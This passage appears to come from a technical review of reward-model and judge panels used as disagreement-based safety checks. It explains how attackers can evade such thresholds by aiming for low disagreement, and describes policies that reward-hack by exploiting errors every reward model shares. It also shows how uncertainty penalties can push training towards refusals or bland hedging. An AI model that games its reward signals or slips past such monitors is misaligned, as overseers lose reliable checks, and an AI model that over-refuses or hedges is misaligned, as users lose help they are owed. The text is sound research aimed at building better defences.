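1. The members of a panel usually share training data, base models or both.
2. Inputs that mislead one member therefore often mislead the others.
3. An attacker can search for low disagreement as well as for a bad answer.
4. So agreement is weaker evidence of a good answer under attack than it is on ordinary requests.

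There is good evidence that shared origins lead models to make similar errors. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies panels of language models acting as judges, reports typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges with different base models but overlapping training texts. By the formula for independent votes, five such judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.7. Asking one model several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model judged pairs of answers correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

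A designer could respond by choosing more varied reward models for the ensemble. Even the ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, which shared a base model and training data, disagreed about the same answers, which the paper attributes to real differences in what they had learned. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments in which ensembles held up better when their members already differed before reward-model training.

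Variety helps, but a low average correlation doesn't guarantee that the members rarely all fail together. Suppose that two panels of three models each face four requests:

| Request | Members misled, panel A | Members misled, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 and 3 |

In both panels, each member is wrong on half the requests, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of zero. But every member of panel A is wrong on the first request, while the members of panel B are never all wrong on the same request. An evader needs only requests that every member gets wrong, and a designer who measured the correlation between pairs would not learn that panel A has such requests. Afrin and Shihab cite a recent proof of this limit for models that choose between fixed options.

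### Whether one model's mistakes carry over

Mistakes don't always transfer between models with shared origins. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to produce answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. In one experiment, the two reward models had the same base model and training data, and differed only in the order of the data. The policy still produced such answers for all 128 test prompts. A third reward model, used as the standard of quality, scored these answers near the bottom of the range.

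The same method succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the highly scored answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

A disagreement threshold would probably have stopped most of these answers, since the search favoured a wide gap between the two models' scores. The experiment shows that many mistakes are unique to one model. It can't show how common shared mistakes are, because it did not reward the policy for finding them. An attacker trying to evade the threshold would instead reward the policy for high scores from both models, which Bukharin and colleagues did not test.

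### Searching for agreement

Attacks on image classifiers support the premise that attackers can aim for low uncertainty. Researchers proposed using a classifier's uncertainty to detect images altered to cause mistakes, because such images tended to raise it. Ledda and colleagues recount that one such detector caught 96% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones. A later attack that also aimed for low uncertainty evaded the detector 98% of the time, but it had to change the images much more.

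In experiments on CIFAR-10, Ledda and colleagues attacked an ensemble of five networks, the closest of their systems to a panel. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the largest change they allowed, the variance of the networks' predictions fell to about one millionth. With dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary, the variance fell only to about one ten-thousandth. They were surprised that the ensemble was the least robust method they tested, and suggested that using more than five networks might help.

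They also mixed 600 photographs from CIFAR-10 with 900 from a related collection containing classes the networks had never seen. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates identified the unfamiliar photographs fairly well. As the attacker altered the unfamiliar photographs more strongly, their uncertainty eventually fell below that of the familiar ones, and the system began to reject familiar photographs first. Under such an attack, a system that abstains above an uncertainty threshold would refuse ordinary requests and answer the unusual ones the threshold was meant to catch.

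Hiding the threshold is a weak defence against this kind of attack, because an attacker who doesn't know it can make the disagreement as low as possible. Randomising the threshold can even make matters worse for honest users. The beekeeper's good answer has a disagreement of 0.26. If the system draws a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 for each request, with every value equally likely, it blocks that answer 80% of the time but never blocks answer C.

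Randomising the members is more promising. An attacker then has to find an answer that suits whichever members the system draws, and the dropout result suggests that this makes low uncertainty harder to reach. But attackers may still reach it, since the attacks on dropout lowered its variance a great deal.

### The cost of satisfying every member

It seems harder to mislead five models than one, and the image experiments confirm that achieving low uncertainty takes an attacker extra effort. Ledda and colleagues found that when an attack aims at a wrong prediction, uncertainty first rises as the prediction changes and falls only as the attacker changes the image further. An attacker who can make only small changes may cause the mistake without bringing the uncertainty back down.

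The attack can take less effort than it appears to, because a threshold doesn't require the members to agree exactly. Suppose four reward models score a harmful answer 0.8 and the harm-avoidance model scores it 0.1. The disagreement is 0.28, so a threshold of 0.2 blocks the answer. The attacker can get it through by raising the harm-avoidance model's score to just 0.3, which is still a poor score. The mean is then 0.7, so a minimum mean of 0.6 wouldn't block the answer either.

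Text also has no obvious counterpart to the limit on changes to an image. A person asking for harmful help can rewrite a request completely, as long as the answer is still useful to them. That condition may be the best protection for a panel of principle-specific models. If every wording that scores well on the harm-avoidance model also removes the dangerous content, the attacker gains nothing from the high score. Nobody has measured how often this is the case.

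### Agreement as evidence under attack

The argument holds even if attackers rarely succeed. About 91% of the 319 unanimous verdicts from Kohli's nine judges were right. If attackers added 100 items on which the judges were unanimously wrong, that share would fall to 69%, even though the judges had not changed.

An attacker could find such items by trial and error. About 2.9% of Kohli's items produced a unanimous wrong verdict with no attacker involved. If each new attempt independently had the same chance, 24 attempts would give a better than even chance of finding one, and 100 would give a 95% chance. Real attempts resemble one another, which makes repeated failure more likely, but a skilled attacker would do better than choosing at random.

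### Error rates when a classifier can reject

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* measured how often attacks succeed against image classifiers that can reject an input. The researchers set each rejection threshold so that the classifier rejected only 5% of the ordinary images it classified correctly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 1% on MNIST (handwritten digits). They then attacked the classifier and its rejection rule together.

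The table compares two rules applied to classifiers with the same kind of training. One rejects an image if the classifier's confidence is low. The other, a consistency check, rejects an image if a small further change would alter the prediction. The figures give the share of images on which the system failed. It failed if an attack led it to accept a wrong prediction, or if it misclassified or rejected the unaltered image. Rejecting an altered image counted as a success.

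| Dataset | Rule | Failures, attack size used in training | Failures, larger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Confidence | 6.0% | 100% |
| MNIST | Consistency | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| SVHN | Confidence | 47.1% | 87.4% |
| SVHN | Consistency | 38.0% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 42.9% | 78.1% |

The consistency check was clearly better, by a huge margin on digits. But it still failed on about two in five photographs, and on about four in five when the attacker could make changes twice as large as those used in training.

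A theorem in the same paper explains why the check helps. When a rule rejects every image close to the boundary between a classifier's two classes, an attacker must move an image across the boundary and past the rejected zone to get a wrong prediction accepted. If that zone extends a quarter of the attacker's budget on each side of the boundary, the attacker can succeed only on images that could be misclassified with three-quarters of the budget without the rule. The rule therefore reduces the attacker's usable budget, but an attacker with enough left can still succeed.

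Tests that don't target the rejection rule can exaggerate its strength. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, an earlier method called CCAT failed on 72.3% of images, much worse than the other rules. The paper attributes this to its use of stronger attacks than those in CCAT's original tests.

### Better accuracy with worse ranking

Developers usually defend image classifiers with adversarial training, which means training them on attacked images. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) asked whether this also keeps the uncertainty estimates useful for abstention. They found that a classifier can get more attacked images right while its uncertainty estimates become worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

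They used two measures of this. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 100% is a perfect ranking and 50% is chance. AUGRC is the share of all images that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible threshold, so lower is better. If $e$ is the error rate with no abstention, the two are related by

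$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

If two images are picked at random and the threshold is set at the uncertainty of the first, AUGRC is the probability that the classifier accepts the second image and gets it wrong. The classifier gets both images wrong with probability $e^2$, and in half of those cases the second has the lower uncertainty and is accepted. It gets only the second wrong with probability $e(1-e)$, and then accepts it only if it mistakenly ranks the second as less uncertain than the first. The first term therefore depends on the number of errors, and the second on how badly the classifier ranks them.

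The table shows the formula's values for results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks designed to change the classifier's prediction. IKL-AT is a recent form of adversarial training, and EV-AT is the method that Sournac and colleagues propose.

| Training | Error rate | AUROC | AUGRC | Part from number of errors | Part from bad ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.4% | 97.5% | 12.3% | 11.7 | 0.6 |
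| IKL-AT | 43.8% | 93.2% | 11.3% | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| EV-AT | 44.6% | 97.0% | 10.7% | 10.0 | 0.7 |

On these attacked images, IKL-AT made fewer errors than standard adversarial training, but the part of its AUGRC due to bad ranking was nearly three times as large. Its total AUGRC was still lower, so it remained the better system. On average across ordinary and attacked images and four ways of preparing the training data, IKL-AT raised accuracy from 68.1% to 69.9% but slightly worsened AUGRC, from 7.85% to 8.00%.

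The damage is easier to see at a fixed error rate. With one way of preparing the data, IKL-AT classified 55% of attacked images correctly. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered roughly 60% of them at a 5% error rate, but it could answer only 23%. Two other existing methods could answer 26% and 18%.

These results probably overstate how well abstention works, because AutoAttack isn't designed to lower uncertainty. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes tends to leave the image near the boundary between classes, where uncertainty is high. Sournac and colleagues also used PGD-100, which keeps altering the image for 100 steps to increase the error. IKL-AT was about four percentage points more accurate under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack, but in one comparison its AUGRC was worse under PGD-100 (14.1% against 12.1%). The formula implies that its AUROC fell from 90% to roughly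 75%. An attack can therefore cause fewer mistakes but get more of them past a threshold.

EV-AT shows that accuracy can improve without making the ranking worse. It trains the classifier to estimate how much evidence supports each class and keep those estimates stable when someone alters the image. It had the best average accuracy and average AUGRC of the methods compared. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger and more difficult collection, it still classified only 19% of attacked images correctly. EV-AT is also a single model, so its results don't show how to make a panel's disagreement robust.

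### A more favourable view of adversarial training

Ledda and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion in their 2024 study, which covered 23 adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They argue that adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates, without any special defence. Their theory concerns a choice between two classes. If the true probability of one class is $z$ and the attacker can shift the classifier's output by $\beta$, training settles on the probability

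$$z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the classifier outputs 82% instead of 90%. An attacker who wants it to output 95% must therefore raise the output by 13 percentage points instead of 5.

Their finding is compatible with that of Sournac and colleagues. Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can move a classifier's uncertainty about an image, while Sournac and colleagues measured whether wrong answers have higher uncertainty than right ones. If a classifier reported the same uncertainty for every image, an attacker couldn't move it, but it would be useless for deciding when to abstain. A developer who wants a reliable threshold therefore needs to test both how far attacks can move the uncertainty and whether it is higher for wrong answers.

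### Tests on reward models and judges

The closest test on reward models suggests that high disagreement is a useful warning of a bad answer, but that low disagreement, which an evader would aim for, does little to separate good answers from bad ones. Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two reward models with answer quality. On answers designed to split the models, more disagreement was strongly associated with lower quality (a correlation of $-0.70$). On ordinary answers, where disagreement was lower, the correlation was only $-0.05$.

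Language models acting as judges are also vulnerable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences and found significant weaknesses across several tasks and in a judging system that Alibaba had deployed. No defence was best on robustness, usefulness and cost together. The attacks targeted single judges, so a panel might have caught some of them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to testing a panel. It compared judges' scores with human ratings of answers that language models had produced under attack, and many judges did little better than chance. Averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either. This would be expected if the judges shared many of their errors, but the study did not test whether they disagreed more on the answers they misjudged. If they did, abstaining when disagreement passed a threshold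 could still have helped, even though averaging did not.

An attacker also has less direct control over a panel than in the image experiments, where the altered image goes straight into the classifier. With a panel, the attacker usually writes only the request, and the policy writes the draft that the reward models score. The attacker must therefore find a request that leads the policy to write a bad draft on which the models agree. This should make evasion harder, unless the policy already tends to write such drafts.

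## Policies that learn to stay where reward models agree

A bad answer can reach users because the reward models largely agree on its score, even if nobody attacks the system. Any method that favours high-scoring answers also favours answers that the reward models overrate, so a policy can come to rely on their errors without any intent to deceive. When all the reward models overrate the same kind of answer, training makes such answers more common.

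### How search finds shared errors

Suppose that one draft in 1,000 opens with a polished preamble that makes the answer worse. Every reward model overrates the preamble so much that a draft containing it always outscores drafts without it. A system that picks the best of 16 drafts will return a draft with the preamble 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 drafts the figure is 63%, and with 12,500 it is almost 100%. The rate rises only because the system compares more drafts, without anyone looking for the flaw in the reward models.

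Reinforcement learning can go further, because each time the policy happens to write the preamble, it gets a high reward, and the next update makes similar drafts more likely. A preamble that at first appeared in one draft in 1,000 can end up in most drafts.

Researchers call it overoptimisation when a reward model's score keeps rising while real quality improves at first and then falls. Averaging an ensemble's scores reduces errors that only one or two members make, but it doesn't help against the preamble.

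### Averaging and penalising

In the beekeeper's case, the formulaic answer C has the highest average score (0.80), so a policy trained on the average drifts towards it even without a penalty for disagreement.

An uncertainty penalty also pushes the policy away from answers the reward models disagree on, whatever the cause. The table shows the mean minus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation for each of the beekeeper's three answers.

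| Penalty strength ($\lambda$) | A (good, unusual) | B (refusal) | C (formulaic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

C scores highest in every row. When $\lambda$ is above about 1.15, the refusal (B) also scores higher than the good answer (A). That figure is the difference between the means of A and B (0.30) divided by the standard deviation of A's scores (0.26). Above it, a policy gets more reward for refusing the beekeeper than for helping, so training with the penalty can lead to over-refusal even in a system with no abstention threshold.

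The usual training objective also determines how far the policy moves. Its optimum gives each answer a probability of

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the score after any penalty. Suppose that the starting model writes A 90% of the time, and B and C 5% each, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Without a penalty, C's share rises to 13%. With $\lambda = 1$ it rises to 59%, and with $\lambda = 2$ to 91%, which leaves A with 6%. If the developer noticed C and found a way to rule it out, the refusal's share would be 0.3% without a penalty and 34% with $\lambda = 2$.

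After this training, the policy has nearly stopped writing A, the only useful answer, but a developer who watched only the panel would think the training had gone well. With $\lambda = 2$, the average score before the penalty rises from 0.69 to 0.78. A disagreement threshold of 0.2 blocks only A, so the abstention rate falls from 90% to 6%.

Other cautious rules have similar effects. The lowest of A's five scores is 0.2, so a policy trained on the panel's minimum would also prefer the refusal. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty from one principle, which is to treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution instead of a single number. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For a panel of $J$ models with scores $s_j$, one formula that connects the three rules is the soft minimum:

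$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-\eta s_j}\right)$$

When $\eta$ is close to zero, this is the mean. For small $\eta$ it is roughly the mean minus $\eta/2$ times the variance, and for very large $\eta$ it approaches the minimum. In the beekeeper's case, the refusal scores higher than A once $\eta$ exceeds about 7.9.

A does better under the median, which ignores a single outlying score, so A and C tie at 0.8. But the median would also ignore the score of a harm-avoidance model that was the only one to detect a real danger.

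### Habits that every member rewards

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether more varied ensembles prevent this drift. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising documents without factual errors. This produced 25 reward models per size for each task.

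For the first two tasks, the reward models learned from human comparisons of pairs of responses. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulled the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, to limit arbitrary offsets between the models' scores.

On data like their training data, the reward models performed almost identically. The largest ones picked the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged once a system selected answers for high scores. Two reward models built on different copies of T5 disagreed on the best of 16 drafts more than half the time, for both summaries and conversations. Training a policy against one reward model also made the reward models disagree more about the policy's answers. Many errors that a policy learns to exploit are therefore specific to one reward model, and disagreement can reveal them.

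Ensembles of five did better than single models. A larger reward model compared the selected Reddit summaries with those of the starting policy. The selected summary won 90% of the time when the ensemble's members came from different copies of T5, and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning. The average for single models was 85.3%. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the minimum helped slightly with smaller models on this task, but the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it.

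The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble, so it could share the ensemble's errors. The researchers therefore used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to choose between answers. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' results, but it detected more cases in which reinforcement learning had made answers worse, so a reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble can evidently miss some of these cases.

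Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies wrote and found five habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent.

| What the reward models scored | What happened to the policy's answers |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness in conversation | Lists appeared in about 50% of answers, compared with 8% in the human preference data |
| Quality of Reddit summaries | Summaries doubled in length |
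| Quality of Reddit summaries | The longest passage copied from the post also doubled |
| Factual accuracy of summaries | Summaries became shorter |
| Factual accuracy of summaries | Fewer summaries contained numbers |

Lists were about equally common among the answers people preferred and those they rejected, so the labels gave no obvious reason to reward them. Yet policies trained on three of the ensemble's five members used lists in about 50% of their answers, and so did the policy trained on the ensemble. Training on the ensemble's average can therefore produce a habit even if some members alone would have produced it less strongly.

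According to Eisenstein and colleagues, reward model ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from their training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into those regions, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Summaries grew longer under the quality models and shorter under the factuality models, although both experiments used the same kind of policy. A panel of principle-specific models might therefore reduce some of these habits better than an ensemble does, because a quality model and an accuracy model would push length in opposite directions. The models could still share other weaknesses, such as copying, which the quality models rewarded and a factuality model would probably not penalize if the sentence came straight from the source. No published experiment appears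 to have tested such a combination.

### A more hopeful experiment

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, concluded that cautious ensembles could nearly eliminate overoptimization. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. They compared three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

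In one set of tests, a system picked the best of up to 12,500 drafts. Quality never fell as the number of drafts grew when the system used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with the faulty ones.

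In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model ($\beta = 0.01$) prevented overoptimisation without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced the quality of the final policy.

These ensembles were of the less varied kind in Eisenstein's comparison, so better ensembles can't explain the better results. A more likely explanation is how Coste and colleagues measured quality. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, both to label the training data for the smaller reward models and to judge the final answers. The experiment could therefore detect only errors that the smaller models didn't inherit from the gold model. If the gold model overrated lists, for example,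 the smaller models would learn to overrate them too, and the final evaluation would count the resulting answers as good.

The deliberate label errors were also random, so they did not consistently favour any feature of an answer, whereas human raters may consistently favour length or confident phrasing. Averaging and penalties should work better against random errors than against consistent ones. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues tracked the trade-off between score and distance from the starting model throughout training.

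*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reported another encouraging result with a design that needs less compute, in which three scoring heads shared one language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell, and the three-headed model largely prevented the fall. The gold score again came from a larger reward model, so the result has the same limitation.

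### A limit on overstatement

Overstatement is the amount by which an answer's score exceeds the quality it deserves. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the average overstatement when a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates. If $\bar{b}$ is the panel's average offset on the prompt and $v$ is the variance of its mean error, the limit is

$$\bar{b} + \sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The proof assumes that each candidate's mean error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$:

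1. The selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$ candidates, so it is enough to limit the largest one.
2. For any positive number $t$, the exponential of $t$ times the largest error is at most the sum of the same exponentials for all the candidates. By the assumption about tails, each exponential averages at most $e^{t^2v/2}$, so the sum averages at most $Ke^{t^2v/2}$.
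3. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ limits the average largest error to $\frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}$.
4. This expression is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

The variance $v$ depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. The next table gives the limit for the five-member panel used earlier, with an error variance of 1 for each member and no offset.

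| Correlation of errors | 4 candidates | 32 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.53 | 2.41 | 3.41 |

Overstatement therefore grows slowly under these assumptions. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises the limit by 41%. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate is at most twice the square-root term. Offsets don't affect this loss because they raise every candidate's score equally.

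Actual losses can be much smaller than the limit. In simulations with 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, Afrin and Shihab found that the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%. For example, with 32 candidates whose quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and a panel whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best candidate's quality averages about 2.07, and the selected candidate's averages about 1.64. Such errors make selection less effective, but the selected answer is still much better than a typical one.

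The polished preamble is a different kind of error. If the panel overrates it by 5 points and it occurs in one draft in 1,000, it adds only 0.025 to the variance. A developer who measured the variance on ordinary drafts would barely notice the error, yet a large enough search will find it. The limit still holds if $v$ is large enough to cover such rare errors, but as Afrin and Shihab point out, an ordinary estimate of the variance doesn't guarantee that it is.

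The proof covers drafts from a fixed distribution. It also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors keep meeting the same conditions throughout. During training, a policy moves towards whatever earned high scores, including regions where the errors are larger, and Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not fully cover this case.

### Audits with real reward models

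Afrin and Shihab also had the four reward models that were worth about 1.5 independent votes score 32 drafts per prompt from two small language models. Compared with a single reward model, the panel reduced overstatement by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but the quality lost through selection fell by only 10% and 16%. A panel can thus make scores more realistic without choosing much better answers. These comparisons are only descriptive, and Afrin and Shihab used another reward model to measure quality.

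A separate audit used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Five reward models scored 32 attempts at each problem, and six rules each combined the scores to pick one attempt. The table shows how many of the 120 test problems each rule picked a correct attempt for, calculated from the published averages.

| Rule | Correct selections |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
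| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on error correlations | 13 |

The three rules that beat the plain mean did so by one problem, which is well within chance. All of them fell far short of the best possible result of 44 out of 120, the number of problems with at least one correct attempt among the 32. The panel of five chose correctly more often than single reward models did on average, by 2.8 percentage points.

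This audit doesn't prove that the rules are equally good. It covered one task and one small language model, which solved only 3% of the items, so there were few correct attempts to find. It also tested selection rather than training, and a penalty has more opportunity to change what the policy writes during training.

Afrin and Shihab tried to use the theory to derive a guarantee for this task without assuming that errors are normally distributed. They estimated the errors from 80 problems, and the guarantee was valid but too loose to be informative. They calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of attempts.

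### Caution about unfamiliar answers

A developer can also penalise answers that are unfamiliar, rather than those on which reward models disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) is inspired by Random Network Distillation, in which one network is trained to match the outputs of a second network with fixed random parameters. The match tends to be poor on inputs unlike the training data, so the error measures unfamiliarity. Such a penalty could catch an answer that every reward model overrates, if the answer is unusual.

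The paper proves that such caution improves on ordinary best-of-$n$ selection, but only in simplified settings that it does not present as realistic models of language or rewards. Caution could also make the result worse in the beekeeper's case. Answer C is formulaic, so it probably resembles the training data, while answer A is unusual. A penalty for unfamiliarity would then widen C's lead.

### Two recent studies of cautious training

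Two studies from 2026 differ on whether cautious training makes a policy safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can make later overoptimisation worse. Its cautious training kept the policy close to a reference model and did not penalise disagreement between reward models.

They first trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on pairs of answers, at three levels of closeness to the reference model ($\beta$ = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each version on school mathematics problems to earn a high average score from three smaller reward models. They measured damage by comparing the relative growth of the reward score with that of accuracy and adding up the stretches where the score grew more.

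| $\beta$ | Damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

According to Sahoo and colleagues, this pattern arises because greater caution narrows the range of answers, the reward models disagree more about that narrower range, and the policy then exploits their unreliable scores. If they are right, a policy could start close to well-tested behaviour and still end up exploiting the reward models.

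The evidence for this is weak. Three settings would fall into a perfectly increasing order by chance one time in six, so the order alone cannot justify the reported significance level below 0.05. The range of answers, measured by entropy, was almost the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82). The paper also states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite. $\beta$ set the strength of a penalty in both stages of training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

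The measure of damage also has problems. For most of training, the difference between the two growth rates was negative, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy grew faster than the score. In the least cautious version, the difference fell to about −3 million, probably because the first accuracy measurement was zero and the formula therefore divided by a tiny constant. The damage figures ignore all negative values, so the ranking is based only on the smaller part of training in which the difference was positive.

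Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a large benefit from penalising disagreement. Most of the experiments took place in grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square towards a goal worth 10 points. Some squares are traps, which pay 4 points per visit although the designer doesn't want the agent to enter them. The agent keeps five estimates of each move's long-term value, and three simulated annotators rate the rewards. If $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ the disagreement among the estimates and $\sigma_h$ the disagreement among the annotators, the agent chooses the move with the highest

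$$\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

at the main setting. On the largest grid, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, while the agent with the discount did so 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Three other cautious methods, which did not use disagreement, gave no improvement.

The simulation made the traps easy to detect. One annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement was highest exactly where the reward was misleading. The paper's theory also assumes that the error in a reward never exceeds some increasing function of the disagreement, which rules out large shared errors.

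A test on the smallest grid gives somewhat better evidence, because it separated the two sources of disagreement. The standard agent entered the trap 16.2 times per episode. An agent that discounted only for disagreement among its own estimates entered it 4 times, and one that discounted only for disagreement among the annotators entered it 9 times. Agents that measured disagreement without acting on it entered the trap at least 13 times. The discount therefore helped even without the artificial signal from the annotators.

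However, the agent may have become too cautious on the largest grid. It earned about 11 points per episode from an average of 2.7 trap visits, and could lose at most 8 points for the steps it took. Its average reward was only 1.23, so under the published rules it could rarely have reached the goal. The paper treats the low reward as a sign that the agent was avoiding traps. An agent that avoids traps by rarely reaching its goal resembles a chatbot that avoids harm by refusing requests.

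The paper also contains reporting errors. On the smallest grid, it gives an average observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0, a difference of 13.1, but it lists the gap as 3.2. The paper also tested agents on a simulated walking robot. The discounted agent stayed near a return of 110, which the paper had defined as stable walking, while other agents reached about 350 by moving in ways that Singha attributes to flaws in the simulator.

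The two studies are compatible because one concerns closeness to a reference model and the other a penalty for disagreement between reward models. Neither tested a disagreement penalty on a language model, so they provide little evidence about how strong such a penalty should be for a chatbot.

### Blandness and hedging

A panel of principle-specific reward models may agree on bland or heavily hedged answers. A vague answer makes few claims that could be false, unfair or dangerous, so several models may not penalize it. Training could favor such answers even if every reward model were accurate.

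Suppose the policy gives the beekeeper a fourth answer: several methods exist, each has drawbacks, and local rules vary. The helpfulness model correctly gives this a mediocre 0.5. The models for honesty, fairness and autonomy each give it 0.8, and the harm-avoidance model gives it 0.9. The mean is 0.76, and the disagreement is 0.14, so the answer is allowed under a threshold of 0.2. It also scores higher than answer A, with or without a penalty for disagreement. The low helpfulness score is outweighed by the scores for the other four principles, which mainly reward the absence of a fault.

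The closest experimental evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers during factuality training. They describe short responses as a simple strategy that all the reward models rewarded. Writing that a company cut "many jobs" instead of 4,200 makes an error less likely but gives the reader less information. On this task, ensembles improved relatively little on single reward models, and using members from different copies of T5 made little difference.

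This argument has limits, because agreement doesn't always favour saying less. Training on summary quality made summaries longer, and training on helpfulness produced lists. Eisenstein and colleagues did not include hedging among the five habits they examined. To test the argument directly, researchers could train the same policy with several strengths of uncertainty penalty, then ask people to count the specific, usable statements in its answers. If the count fell as the penalty grew while the panel's scores held steady, the penalty would be making the policy vaguer.

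## What a better threshold or panel can repair

A designer whose system refuses too much, or lets too many bad answers through, will probably start by moving the threshold. The classic advice on where to put it is Chow's rule, from 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule in a general form, in which a system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining.

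### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a bad answer carries a penalty of 10, a refusal a penalty of 1 and a good answer no penalty. An answer with probability $p$ of being bad has an expected penalty of $10p$, so the system should abstain when $10p > 1$, that is, when the chance of a bad answer exceeds 10%. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) express the same trade-off in rewards. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 9$ this is 90%, which matches the 10% cut-off above.

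How much worse a bad answer is than a refusal depends on the request, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that allows for this. If a tasteless joke is twice as bad as a refusal, the system should abstain when the chance of making one exceeds 50%. If help with a pathogen is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal, the system should abstain when the chance of giving it exceeds 0.1%.

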